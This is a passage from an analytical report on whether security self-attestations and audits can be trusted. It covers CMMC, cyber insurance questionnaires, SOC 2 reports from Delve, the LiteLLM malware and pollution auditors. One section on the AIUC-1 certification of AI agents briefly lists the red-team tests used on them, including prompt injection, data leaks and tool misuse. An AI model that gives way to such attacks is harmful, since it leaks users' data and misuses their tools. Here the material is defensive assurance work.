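The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body under contract to the department, authorises the assessors (C3PAOs), and government assessors inspect each candidate's computer systems. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department had not carried out this authorisation process effectively. It had no quality-assurance process to make sure that the Cyber AB was enforcing the requirements for C3PAOs, which raised the risk that unqualified assessors would issue certificates. The department was taking the Cyber AB's word for the assessors, much as it had taken the contractors' word for their networks.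 The contractor also chooses and pays its C3PAO, an arrangement that field experiments have linked to lenient auditing.

A C3PAO's visit is still a stronger check than a form. Even a moderately careful assessor would be unlikely to miss 86 absent controls, though she might well overlook the difference between 97 and 105.

### The suspension of July 2026

The department began to phase CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025. In Phase I, contractors could assess themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have made an outside assessment a condition of winning contracts that involve CUI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The department suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026.

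The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) gives the official reasons. It argues that CMMC had produced prohibitive costs and bureaucracy instead of better security, and was pushing innovative companies out of defence work. Phase I self-assessment stays in force, and contractors are still contractually required to protect the information. The department also promised "select government-led assessments" while a task force reviewed the programme.

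According to Secureframe, contracting officers must now accept self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. They must remove requirements for outside assessment from open solicitations, and from existing contracts when an option or amendment comes up. The order covers assessments by the department's own staff as well as those by C3PAOs. Including the department's assessments is hard to justify by the burden on small firms, because they were for the contracts with the most sensitive data.

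The cost argument against outside certification has some force. According to the SBA estimate in Secureframe's log, outside certification costs about $593,800 in total, which is $205,200 more than self-assessment. That could wipe out a machine shop's profit on one modest Pentagon contract, and the shop might reasonably return to civilian work. But self-assessment would still cost $388,600, about two thirds of the total. No small company spends that much on assessment alone, so most of the money presumably goes to security that its contracts have required for years. The Pentagon's own 2021 estimates were also much lower, from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment.

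*Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists both cost and a shortage of assessors, and the shortage is the better argument. Poireault reports that about 80,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment under Phase II. In March 2026 there were 103 authorised assessment organisations (C3PAOs), and they and their predecessors had issued 1,074 Level 2 certificates. Assessing 80,000 companies every three years would require each C3PAO to complete about 260 assessments a year, or about one every working day.

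The Cyber AB had stressed that November 2026 was only the earliest date the requirement could appear in new contracts. Demand for assessors would have built up gradually, and more might have entered the market. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and that issuing many waivers could undermine the whole programme. The department agreed to write a plan. Four months later it stopped the phase that needed the assessors. It could have used the existing assessors by keeping the requirement for the most sensitive contracts and delaying it for the rest.

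Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has since argued that an assessment describes one moment, while threats change constantly. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Her argument is just as true of the self-assessment that remains, which nobody independent confirms.

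Davies also complained that CMMC had nothing about keeping a production line running during an attack. This is slightly overstated, since a contractor must document its factory control systems and an assessor may spot-check them. But her underlying point is sound, because the 110 requirements exist to keep information confidential. Like Cyber Essentials, they do not require a firm to make backups, though they do require it to keep any backups confidential. That is a reason to add requirements about recovery, but it does not affect who should check the existing ones.

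### What contractors and assessors replied

The department invited comments until 14 August. Davies said in September that it had received more than 1,100 responses, and that over half favoured pausing the programme and seeking some reform. This majority is hard to interpret. By Secureframe's count, five of the seven questions were about cost and administrative burden, and the SBA Office of Advocacy notes that the department also asked about "optimizing self-attestation capabilities". Companies that wanted relief had the most reason to respond, and some respondents may well have wanted reform without a pause.

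The content of the replies is more useful than the vote. *CMMC Pause*, by the security vendor Hive Systems, summarises Federal News Network's reporting on internal department summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also cited the price of outside assessments, but most of the other expenses come from the 110 requirements and will remain whoever does the checking.

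The government causes much of the uncertainty that suppliers complain about. Officials mark documents as CUI inconsistently, and a supplier that cannot tell whether a drawing counts may have to secure its whole network. According to Secureframe's summary, the SBA's advocacy office called this the most frequent concern among small businesses. The Professional Services Council, a trade group, wanted the department to run the programme better, not weaken or postpone it. Clearer marking would narrow many assessments and cut their cost without lowering the standard of proof.

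Universities also do defence research, and *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that their technology association asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts. The Cyber AB defended its market of private assessors as "the converse of bureaucracy" while supporting less duplicated paperwork and more consistent interpretation. It has an interest in the market's survival, as do the assessment firms that invested in preparing for Phase II. Katie Arrington, who formerly held Davies's post at the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

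The suspension also faces a legal objection, because the department had written CMMC into federal regulations and then suspended its central requirement through two memoranda. Rishikof and Michael McLaughlin (2026) warned in *Rulemaking by Memo* that the suspension might not survive in court. A Florida assessment firm has since sued, accusing the department of bypassing public rulemaking, as DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*.

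### Where the programme stands now

The task force was due to report within about two and a half months of the suspension. Davies promised to publish the report but declined to name the task force's members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes the short- and medium-term steps the task force had outlined by late October. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work firms have already done under other security standards, and different deadlines for fixing gaps. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. At the end of October, nobody had approved any of these options, and there was no new date for outside assessments.

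A narrower restart could address much of the complaint about cost, depending on who remains covered. Rockwell suggested to CRN that small firms which hold no digital CUI could move to a lower level, with large contractors controlling what they send to those firms. This would save money at firms that hold little worth stealing. It would also tempt some firms to claim falsely that they hold no digital CUI, so the scheme would need occasional checks.

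Contractors can still get certified voluntarily, and some large companies require it. In April 2026, L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) to send proof of certification by the end of July if the government contract required it. L3Harris doesn't have to relax a rule it set for its own reasons. Lockheed Martin took a different approach in July. According to Secureframe, suppliers that attest to Level 2, even on the basis of a self-assessment, skip Lockheed's cyber risk survey and get a "Green" rating by default.

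## Ransomware and the security questionnaires of cyber insurers

Cyber insurers also rely on what applicants report about themselves, but an insurer that believes a false answer may have to pay a claim as a result. The insurers' questionnaires act as a gate, since a firm with poor answers may have to pay more for insurance or go without it.

Insurers' questions became more demanding as ransomware losses rose. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, dates the change to 2019, when attacks began to affect the price and terms of cover. Some organisations found cover almost impossible to buy. Marsh's specialists listed 12 controls, and a firm that was weak on any of them risked refusal. The controls include multi-factor authentication, monitoring, prompt updates, a rehearsed incident plan and "secured, encrypted, and tested backups".

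These controls act at different points in an attack. A typical intruder logs in with a stolen password, explores the network for days, copies files and then encrypts everything. MFA may block the login, monitoring may detect the intruder exploring the network, and a good backup lets the victim recover without paying for a key, although the intruder still has the copied files.

Marsh's form has separate questions about MFA for all remote logins, all administrator accounts, and the most sensitive data and systems, because a firm can use MFA in some of these places but not others. Its monitoring questions cover whether a security team has set alert thresholds and watches for unauthorised connections, and whether the team works around the clock.

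Government guidance covers many of the same topics as insurers' questionnaires. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker et al., 2026) updates a 2022 NIST guide that applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to ransomware. The framework groups login checks and backups under "protect", monitoring under "detect" and restoring systems under "recover". Since 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has also offered a self-assessment called the Ransomware Readiness Assessment, which asks about backups, user access, updates and monitoring. Neither has a pass mark, and an organisation faces no penalty for doing badly, whereas insurers use the answers to similar questions to set prices.

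### The attestation that cost a manufacturer its policy

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with about 150 employees, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy in early 2022. In March its president signed the application and a separate "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation" (JD Supra, 2022). According to H-ISAC (2022), a health-sector group that shares cyber threat information, Travelers told the court that ICS had affirmed in both documents that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for many purposes. The $1 million policy took effect on 4 April.

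The law firm Reed Smith (2022) notes that ransomware hit ICS in May, apparently for the second time in two years. Travelers refused the claim and sued on 6 July. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers alleged that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, not its server or other systems. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers also said it would not have issued the policy had it known. Travelers asked for rescission, which treats a contract as though it had never existed.

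ICS gave in within two months, agreeing with Travelers on 26 August to have the court declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", with no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* adds that the court entered judgment for Travelers on that basis. So no judge ruled on what the form required or whether the president knew that an answer was wrong. He may have believed that a code prompt at the firewall meant the company "had MFA".

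The attestation protected Travelers but did not make ICS more secure. If someone had asked in March to watch an administrator log in to the server, ICS could have fixed the gap or at least known that it had no insurance. An insurer that can cancel a policy after a loss has less reason to check beforehand. In *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, Lawton (2022) thought the case might change how underwriters treat attestations.

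Insurers have a strong reason to check a firm's questionnaire after an attack, but most firms aren't attacked in any given year. In Marsh's data for the year to November 2021, 9.6% of firms had an incident that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer, so more than nine in ten questionnaires didn't get even this late check.

### Hamilton's half-finished rollout

Hamilton, Ontario, had multi-factor authentication (MFA) in some places when ransomware struck on 25 February 2024. Staff had known since autumn 2022 that the city's insurance policy required it. They piloted it in a few departments in 2023 and were preparing the full rollout when the attack came.

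Hamilton's policy excluded losses whose root cause was the absence of multi-factor authentication (Global News, 2025). The insurer refused the city's claim, which the local broadcaster CHCH puts at $5 million (Canadian). The city commissioned an outside review, which found that the refusal was in line with the policy (CP24, 2025). By then the attack had cost the city $18.3 million, including more than $14 million for external experts. A successful claim would have covered about 27% of the total.

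This exclusion was narrower than the rescission at ICS because it applied only if the missing control had caused the loss. The city's acting chief information officer told reporters that the intruders would have got in even with MFA. The outside review is evidence against his claim, but it was a review of the insurer's decision, and forensic evidence would be needed to settle whether MFA would have stopped the intruders.

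For a city in Hamilton's position, it would be better to ask how many accounts can log in from outside the network, and how many of those can do so with only a password, than to ask a yes-or-no question about MFA.

### One portal at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare's policy required multi-factor authentication, but criminals got in through a portal that lacked it. The company processes about 15 billion medical claims a year, nearly 40% of all U.S. claims, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest private health insurer, bought it in October 2022.

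In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive, described a ransomware attack on the company to the Senate. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter a Citrix remote-desktop portal that had no MFA. They moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after entering, launched ransomware. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin.

The senators then asked in writing whether the server had broken the MFA policy or the policy made an exception for old servers. UnitedHealth Group replied in its *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* that its own policies and Change's required MFA on external-facing applications, and that staff were still bringing this older server up to standard. That leaves open whether anyone had approved an exception. Some 18 months after the purchase, Witty told the House that he was still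 trying to find out why the server lacked MFA.

UnitedHealth's security looked strong on paper. The company had more than 1,300 security staff, spent about $300 million a year on security, discussed it at every quarterly meeting of a board committee, and had a programme to apply priority controls to companies it bought. It could truthfully have answered "yes" to a questionnaire asking whether its policy required MFA for remote access. To find a login page without MFA, someone had to list every login page that Change exposed to the internet and try each one.

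Some of Change's systems were also certified under HITRUST, a security certification common in American health care. One senator asked who had done the audits and whether they had caught the missing MFA. UnitedHealth answered that it held HITRUST certificates for many applications, "including certain of Change Healthcare's systems", but it named no auditor and did not say whether the certificates covered the portal. The portal may have been outside the scope of audits that were otherwise done correctly, so the attack is not evidence of a false pass.

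*UnitedHealth Lacked Cyber Insurance, Paid $22 Million Ransom* (Today's General Counsel, 2024) reports that Witty told the House UnitedHealth was "self-insured", so no insurer's questionnaire failed here either.

### Having backups and being able to restore them

Hamilton and Change Healthcare both had backups. Hamilton still could not recover several systems, including those for permits, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Witty testified that the attackers locked Change's backup systems too, which slowed recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

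Some of Change's older backups survived, but the company could not trust the network they came from, so it built a new one. It replaced thousands of laptops, changed passwords and encryption keys, and had at least two vendors scan each service before relaunching it. It restored pharmacy services first, and by 7 March, two weeks after the attack, 99% of pharmacies could process claims again. In June, UnitedHealth reported that it had restored roughly 90% of Change's functions.

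A firm that answers "yes, we have backups" may not know whether an intruder with an administrator's password could delete them, whether they include the settings and keys that its software needs to run, or how long a restore takes. Suppose a firm keeps 60 terabytes at a remote site and has a connection of one gigabit per second. Copying the data back would take more than five and a half days, even at full speed. If the firm can survive only two days without its systems, it could fail before the restore finishes, even though its backups are intact.

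A timed restore would answer most of these questions. Staff rebuild an important system on clean machines, using only the backups and none of the passwords from the live network. Timing ends when the people who use the system confirm they can do their work. The firm then compares the time with the longest outage it could survive and notes how much recent data it lost. Marsh's list includes "tested" backups, but a firm could truthfully say it had tested its backups after recovering only one spreadsheet.

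### Do the answers predict claims?

Insurers and brokers know which applicants later suffered losses, so they can check whether the answers on a form predict them. In the 2023 report, Marsh matched firms' self-assessments with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. The report doesn't give the number of firms, but Marsh mentions "hundreds of responses" on its website.

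For each question, the analysts divided the incident rate among firms that answered no by the rate among firms that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means firms without the control had incidents twice as often.

| What the firm says it does | Share answering yes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Manages administrator rights on individual computers with a dedicated tool | 35% | 2.92 |
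| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Aims to fix critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 |
| Requires MFA for all remote logins | not given | 1.25 |
| Requires MFA for all administrator accounts | not given | 0.85 |
| Requires MFA for its most sensitive data or systems | not given | 0.84 |
| Does all three of the MFA items | not given | 1.44 |

Marsh concludes that MFA has a strong effect only when a firm uses it broadly. That fits what happened at Hamilton and Change, but the numbers support it less firmly than Marsh suggests. Firms that required MFA for administrators had incidents about 18% more often than firms that did not. MFA surely doesn't attract attackers, so the cause must be chance or some other difference between the firms. For example, large firms may be more likely both to have MFA and to be targets. Chance or firm size could just as easily have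 distorted the 1.44 ratio, and Marsh gives no margin of error for any of the ratios.

False answers could also make a good control look weak. In an invented example, MFA halves the yearly chance of an incident, from 10% to 5%, but 40% of the firms that answer yes don't have it. The incident rate among firms answering yes is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. If every "no" is true, the rate among firms answering no is 10%, which is 1.43 times as high and almost exactly the ratio Marsh found. A weaker control with honest answers would produce the same ratio, so an insurer can't tell the two apart without checking some of the answers.

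The result for hardening, which Marsh presents as its main finding, has a different weakness, because only 4% of firms answered no. In a sample of 500, that would be 20 firms, and the ratio of 5.6 and overall incident rate of 9.6% imply that about nine of them had an incident. If four of those nine had avoided one, the ratio would have fallen to about 3. Hardening would still look useful, but perhaps no more so than managing administrator rights.

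Some questionnaire answers may predict fewer incidents only because careful firms give them. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet a target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week was more strongly linked to fewer incidents than a target for critical flaws. A firm that quickly fixes lesser flaws is probably diligent in other ways too. Marsh analysed each control separately and warns that firms tend to have several at once. The claims figures for UK firms with Cyber Essentials have the same problem.

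Marsh McLennan (2025) later found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. Rehearsals might help staff contain an intrusion before it becomes serious. But they mostly prepare a firm for the aftermath of a break-in, so part of the 13% probably reflects other differences between firms that rehearse and firms that don't.

The data may also omit firms that insurers turned away for poor security, which would have been the most useful for comparison. Firms have little reason to report an incident that costs less than their policy's excess. Schools and universities had an incident rate of 18.8%, against 7.0% for manufacturers, so a control that is rarer in education could look protective even if it had no effect. For one question about managing devices, Marsh counted an answer as "yes" if the firm covered at least 75% of them,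 although an intruder could use one of the rest.

The 2023 study also left out backups because it examined how often incidents happen, not how much they cost. It therefore offers no evidence on whether firms that reported tested backups recovered faster.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as writing software or changing a customer's booking. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, wants to certify these agents and then insure them. Fortune (2025) reported that its founders cite the insurance industry's role in creating safety tests for electrical appliances and cars.

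The certificate, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, including keeping passwords secret, running code in isolation and human oversight. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes the first certified platform for coding agents. The platform's customers get cover through Lloyd's of London. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the AICPA, the American accountants' association, became AIUC's partner in a certification for AI systems and agents in October 2026.

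According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the applicant close any gaps, then tests the agent, and an audit of the evidence follows. The tests try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful content or obey malicious instructions planted in its input (prompt injection). The voice-agent company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months between yearly audits.

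This is much better evidence than the form ICS signed, because somebody attacks the system. But even thousands of tests can miss rare failures. If an agent failed none of 5,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent handling 100,000 similar conversations a month would fail about 60 times. Real attackers also adapt to what the agent does, unlike a fixed set of scenarios.

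Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A customer may be using a different agent. He also warns that a vendor can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone, so a buyer should ask which requirements AIUC tested.

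AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports that the founders defend this arrangement by arguing that a lax certificate would cost AIUC money, since it would bear losses on the agents it had passed. This is a good argument if AIUC carries much of the risk. Stan describes AIUC as underwriting the insurance, with the cover provided through Lloyd's of London, where several insurers often share a risk. If other insurers bear most of the losses, they have more reason than AIUC to insist on hard tests.

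Neither AIUC nor its insurers appear to have published data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses, though the certificate is too new for this to count heavily against it. If uncertified agents led to claims as often as Marsh's clients had incidents, about one in ten a year, and certification halved that rate, an insurer would need about 430 certified agents and 430 uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

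The uncertified agents may be harder to find, because AIUC sells its insurance to companies that have the certificate. But AIUC could still compare the agents it insures with one another. Each has a record of how many simulated attacks succeeded against it. If the tests measure real risk, the agents with the worst records should later produce the most claims.

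## The Delve audit reports and the question of who pays the auditor

An accountant who signs a security report on a software company risks much less than an insurer does, because the company pays her fee while its customers are the ones who rely on her work. The report is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), and many American businesses won't buy software from a company without one. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of writing the accountants' findings for them, which Delve denies.

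### Who writes a SOC 2 report

The AICPA, an accountants' association, sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. According to TechInformed, which draws on the association's definition, a report can cover five subjects: security, privacy, confidentiality, availability, and whether the system processes data correctly. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others.

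Unlike Cyber Essentials, SOC 2 has no fixed list of controls. It sets broad criteria, such as restricting access to systems, and each company writes its own controls to meet them. Two companies with clean reports may therefore have committed to quite different controls.

| Part of the report | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The accountant | What she examined, and her overall opinion |
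| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria |
| System description | The company | Its product, infrastructure, staff and security measures |
| Controls and tests | The company lists the controls; the accountant writes the tests and results | What she did to check each control, and what she found |
| Other information (optional) | The company | For example, an explanation of a failed test |

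Suppose a company's list of controls requires managers to close a departing employee's accounts within 24 hours. The accountant might get the names of everyone who left, pick 25 of them, and compare each person's last day at work with the date their accounts closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, she records an exception. She can still give a clean opinion if the exceptions are minor, or a qualified one if they are serious. SOC 2 has no formal pass or certificate, but salespeople still say "SOC 2 certified", and buyers tend to treat a clean report as a pass.

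The test results have to come from an outsider because the company has already vouched for itself in its signed assertion. If the company also wrote the results, or paid a consultant to write them, the report would just repeat the company's own claims under an accountant's name. According to TechInformed, the AICPA holds that accountants who do this work should be independent in fact and in appearance.

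There are two types of report. In a Type I, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type II, she also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type I might establish that on 30 June the company had a sensible procedure for departing employees and a system capable of following it. Only a Type II would involve checking whether the company followed the procedure for the people who left between April and June. If nobody left, she has to report that she couldn't test the control.

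A Type II report is much better evidence because it draws on records of real work. But nobody attacks the system during the audit, so a company can pass with a control that works on ordinary days but would fail against a determined intruder.

### What the leaked drafts appear to show

Delve sells software that collects a company's security evidence and helps the company work towards a SOC 2 report. According to Inc., Delve had more than 1,000 customers by January 2026 and had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation.

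The accusations come from *Delve* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of those customers. In December 2025, someone emailed several hundred customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver and people at other customers then analysed 575 files from the leak, made up of 494 draft SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard.

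DeepDelver alleges that 493 of the 494 drafts contain the same sentence about security software on staff computers, in the part where each company is supposed to describe its own system. Nearly all of them also share the same grammatical mistakes. Some drafts already contained the accountant's tests, results and favourable opinion before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature.

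The most serious allegation concerns the 259 Type II drafts, which according to DeepDelver all contain identical tests with identical results. Every draft states that the accountant could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, and that sentence is missing the same verb each time. Every draft also states that no customer had left and that no significant change in people or roles had occurred. For a control that requires the company to hold cyber insurance, every draft gives a result about security incidents instead.

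The 493 matching descriptions are the weaker evidence, though the number is more striking. The company is responsible for writing the description, and DeepDelver concedes that some other compliance firms help with it. A copied description may well be inaccurate, but copying it doesn't attribute statements to an accountant who never made them.

The identical results are much harder to explain. Suppose 95% of companies have no significant change in people or roles during the monitoring period, which DeepDelver puts at three months. That is a high estimate for startups, which hire constantly. If the companies were independent of one another, the chance that all 259 had no such change would be about one in 590,000. Even if the share were 99%, the chance would be only 7%, and every company would also have had to keep all its customers.

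One draft had its own system description, written by a subsidiary of a listed company. DeepDelver alleges that the draft's controls, tests and results were still the same as every other company's, and that many of the measures the subsidiary had described did not appear among the tests.

DeepDelver also says the platform supplied board minutes for meetings that never took place, a standard set of ten risks, and a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. Delve allegedly marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had missed the start of the monitoring period. These claims depend more heavily on the word of an anonymous and angry customer than the claim about matching sentences, which anyone with the leaked drafts can check.

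### Delve's denial and the final reports

Delve answered on 20 March with *Response to Misleading Claims*, in which it denies conducting audits or issuing reports. Delve says that its software gathers information, auditors get access to the evidence, and the customer receives a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve adds that overlap between reports is normal because compliance platforms use fixed sets of controls, that auditors supply the report templates, and that the ready-made board minutes are starting points that customers must revise.

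This is a reasonable explanation for the 493 matching descriptions, since accountants working from a shared list of controls would run the same tests. It doesn't explain why they all found the same things in the 259 matching sets of results.

Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts. If, as Delve says, the drafts were written before the testing, their results might be placeholders that an auditor later replaces. DeepDelver claims to have compared several final reports with their drafts and found that the only difference in the text was the auditor's digital signature. That comparison covered only a handful of reports out of hundreds, but any customer with a final Type II report could check theirs in five minutes by looking up the line about departing customers and asking the sales team whether it was true.

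Even a complete match between drafts and final reports would not show who was most at fault. If auditors gave Delve a template with the results already filled in, and then signed whatever Delve returned, they would bear much of the blame.

By 24 March, TechInformed reports, Delve was offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in to a company's systems. Its chief executive then published *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, which apologises to customers for the inconvenience and admits that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had removed some audit firms from its network, put customers in direct contact with their auditors, and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows".

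In the same statement, Delve says it believes its accuser is an attacker who bought its product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it for a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and material taken out of context. Delve describes the stolen spreadsheet as its own, so the drafts are unlikely to be forgeries. How the files got out might matter a great deal in court, but the accuser's motives have no bearing on whether an accountant tested anything.

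The re-audits could provide the missing evidence. If new auditors examined a few hundred of the same companies and nearly all kept a clean report, the original reports would look careless at worst. Many new exceptions would suggest false passes. But Delve is paying for the re-audits, so the strength of the evidence would depend on who chose the new auditors and whether customers were free to publish the results.

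ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an amended complaint filed in a Texas federal court on 5 April 2026. The plaintiffs, who seek to represent a larger class, accuse Delve and other defendants of fabricating at least 494 compliance reports. As of April, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that don't reflect real controls if the allegations are accurate.

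### Malware in LiteLLM

Two of the other defendants in Texas were victims of an attack that came to light on 24 March, four days after Delve answered DeepDelver's post. LiteLLM is a free software package that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its maker advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate that it had obtained with Delve's help, as Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*.

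The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system used to look for security flaws in software. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, says somebody used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of it on 19 March. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM named three weaknesses of its own that widened the damage: it had not "pinned" Trivy to a fixed version, it kept unchanging release credentials where programs running in the build system could read them, and it shared one build environment too widely.

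On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python packages. They sent the attackers passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from any machine that installed them. A bug in the malware made machines crash, which led to its discovery, and PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would have been about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, clean versions.

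Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, was one victim. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but it is a defendant in the Texas case along with Delve and LiteLLM's maker.

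An honest and careful accountant could have given LiteLLM a clean SOC 2 report a month before the attack, so the attack doesn't prove that the company's report was worthless. She would have tested the controls on the company's list, using samples from a past period, without searching its suppliers' software for tampering. Apostol similarly notes that standard compliance audits establish baseline policies and don't in themselves stop malware from arriving through a dependency, the outside software that a program relies on.

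The breach is evidence against the report only if companies with sham reports are more likely to suffer this kind of attack than companies with honest ones. That is doubtful here, because the malware came in through a security scanner, and a company too careless to scan its code would not have been exposed to it.

The three weaknesses that LiteLLM named are more useful than the breach itself for judging its audit report. Suppose the report had listed a control requiring staff to change the release credentials every 90 days, and the accountant had recorded no exceptions, but the credentials had stayed the same for a year. That would have been a false pass even if nobody had attacked. If the report contained no such control, it may have been accurate but thin. SOC 2 also has a criterion for managing vendors, which an accountant can report that a company is failing, but accountants could reasonably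 disagree about whether a free scanner counts as a vendor. To find out whether the report was wrong, somebody would have to compare it with LiteLLM's systems as they were during the audit period.

LiteLLM has since announced that it will get certified again, using Delve's competitor Vanta and new independent auditors. The Texas plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate. The announcement doesn't show that, because any company in LiteLLM's position that week would have wanted new certificates to reassure its customers, whatever it thought of the old ones.

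### Why nobody wanted a stricter accountant

DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve reflects worse on the whole market than on one company. Delve's best offer for SOC 2 was $15,000 until the customer mentioned a competitor, when it fell to $6,000. For that price, Delve also promised ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits cost nothing, $6,000 for 200 hours of expert work is $30 an hour. DeepDelver's employer signed anyway, and got an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

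The employer then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. When the employer's prospective customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software answered them from those policies, and DeepDelver admits that the company kept quiet about the errors. Some buyers asked for proof, and deals fell through, but in DeepDelver's experience quite a few never looked at the report. The seller wanted a cheap report and many buyers wanted something to put on file, so there was no obvious customer who would pay for a strict accountant.

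The concern probably extends beyond Delve. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warned company boards in June about "SOC audit mills" that sell cheap, easy assurance. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in compliance itself and gains if buyers distrust cheaper rivals, so the comparison warrants some skepticism.

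A platform like Delve may also worsen the old conflict of interest. An accountant who is strict with an ordinary client risks losing one fee. If a platform sends her hundreds of clients, a reputation for strictness could cost her most of her income. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers over a six-month period used one of two audit firms. Delve says customers could always choose their own auditor.

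### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed audit system, while the rest kept hiring auditors as before.

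The reform made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose lenient ones. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated the readings at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if these checks showed their readings were accurate.

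Under the old system, the audit reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors therefore passed 93% of plants when only 41% met the limit, so even if every compliant plant passed, at most 44% of the passes were correct. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that real chimney emissions don't show.

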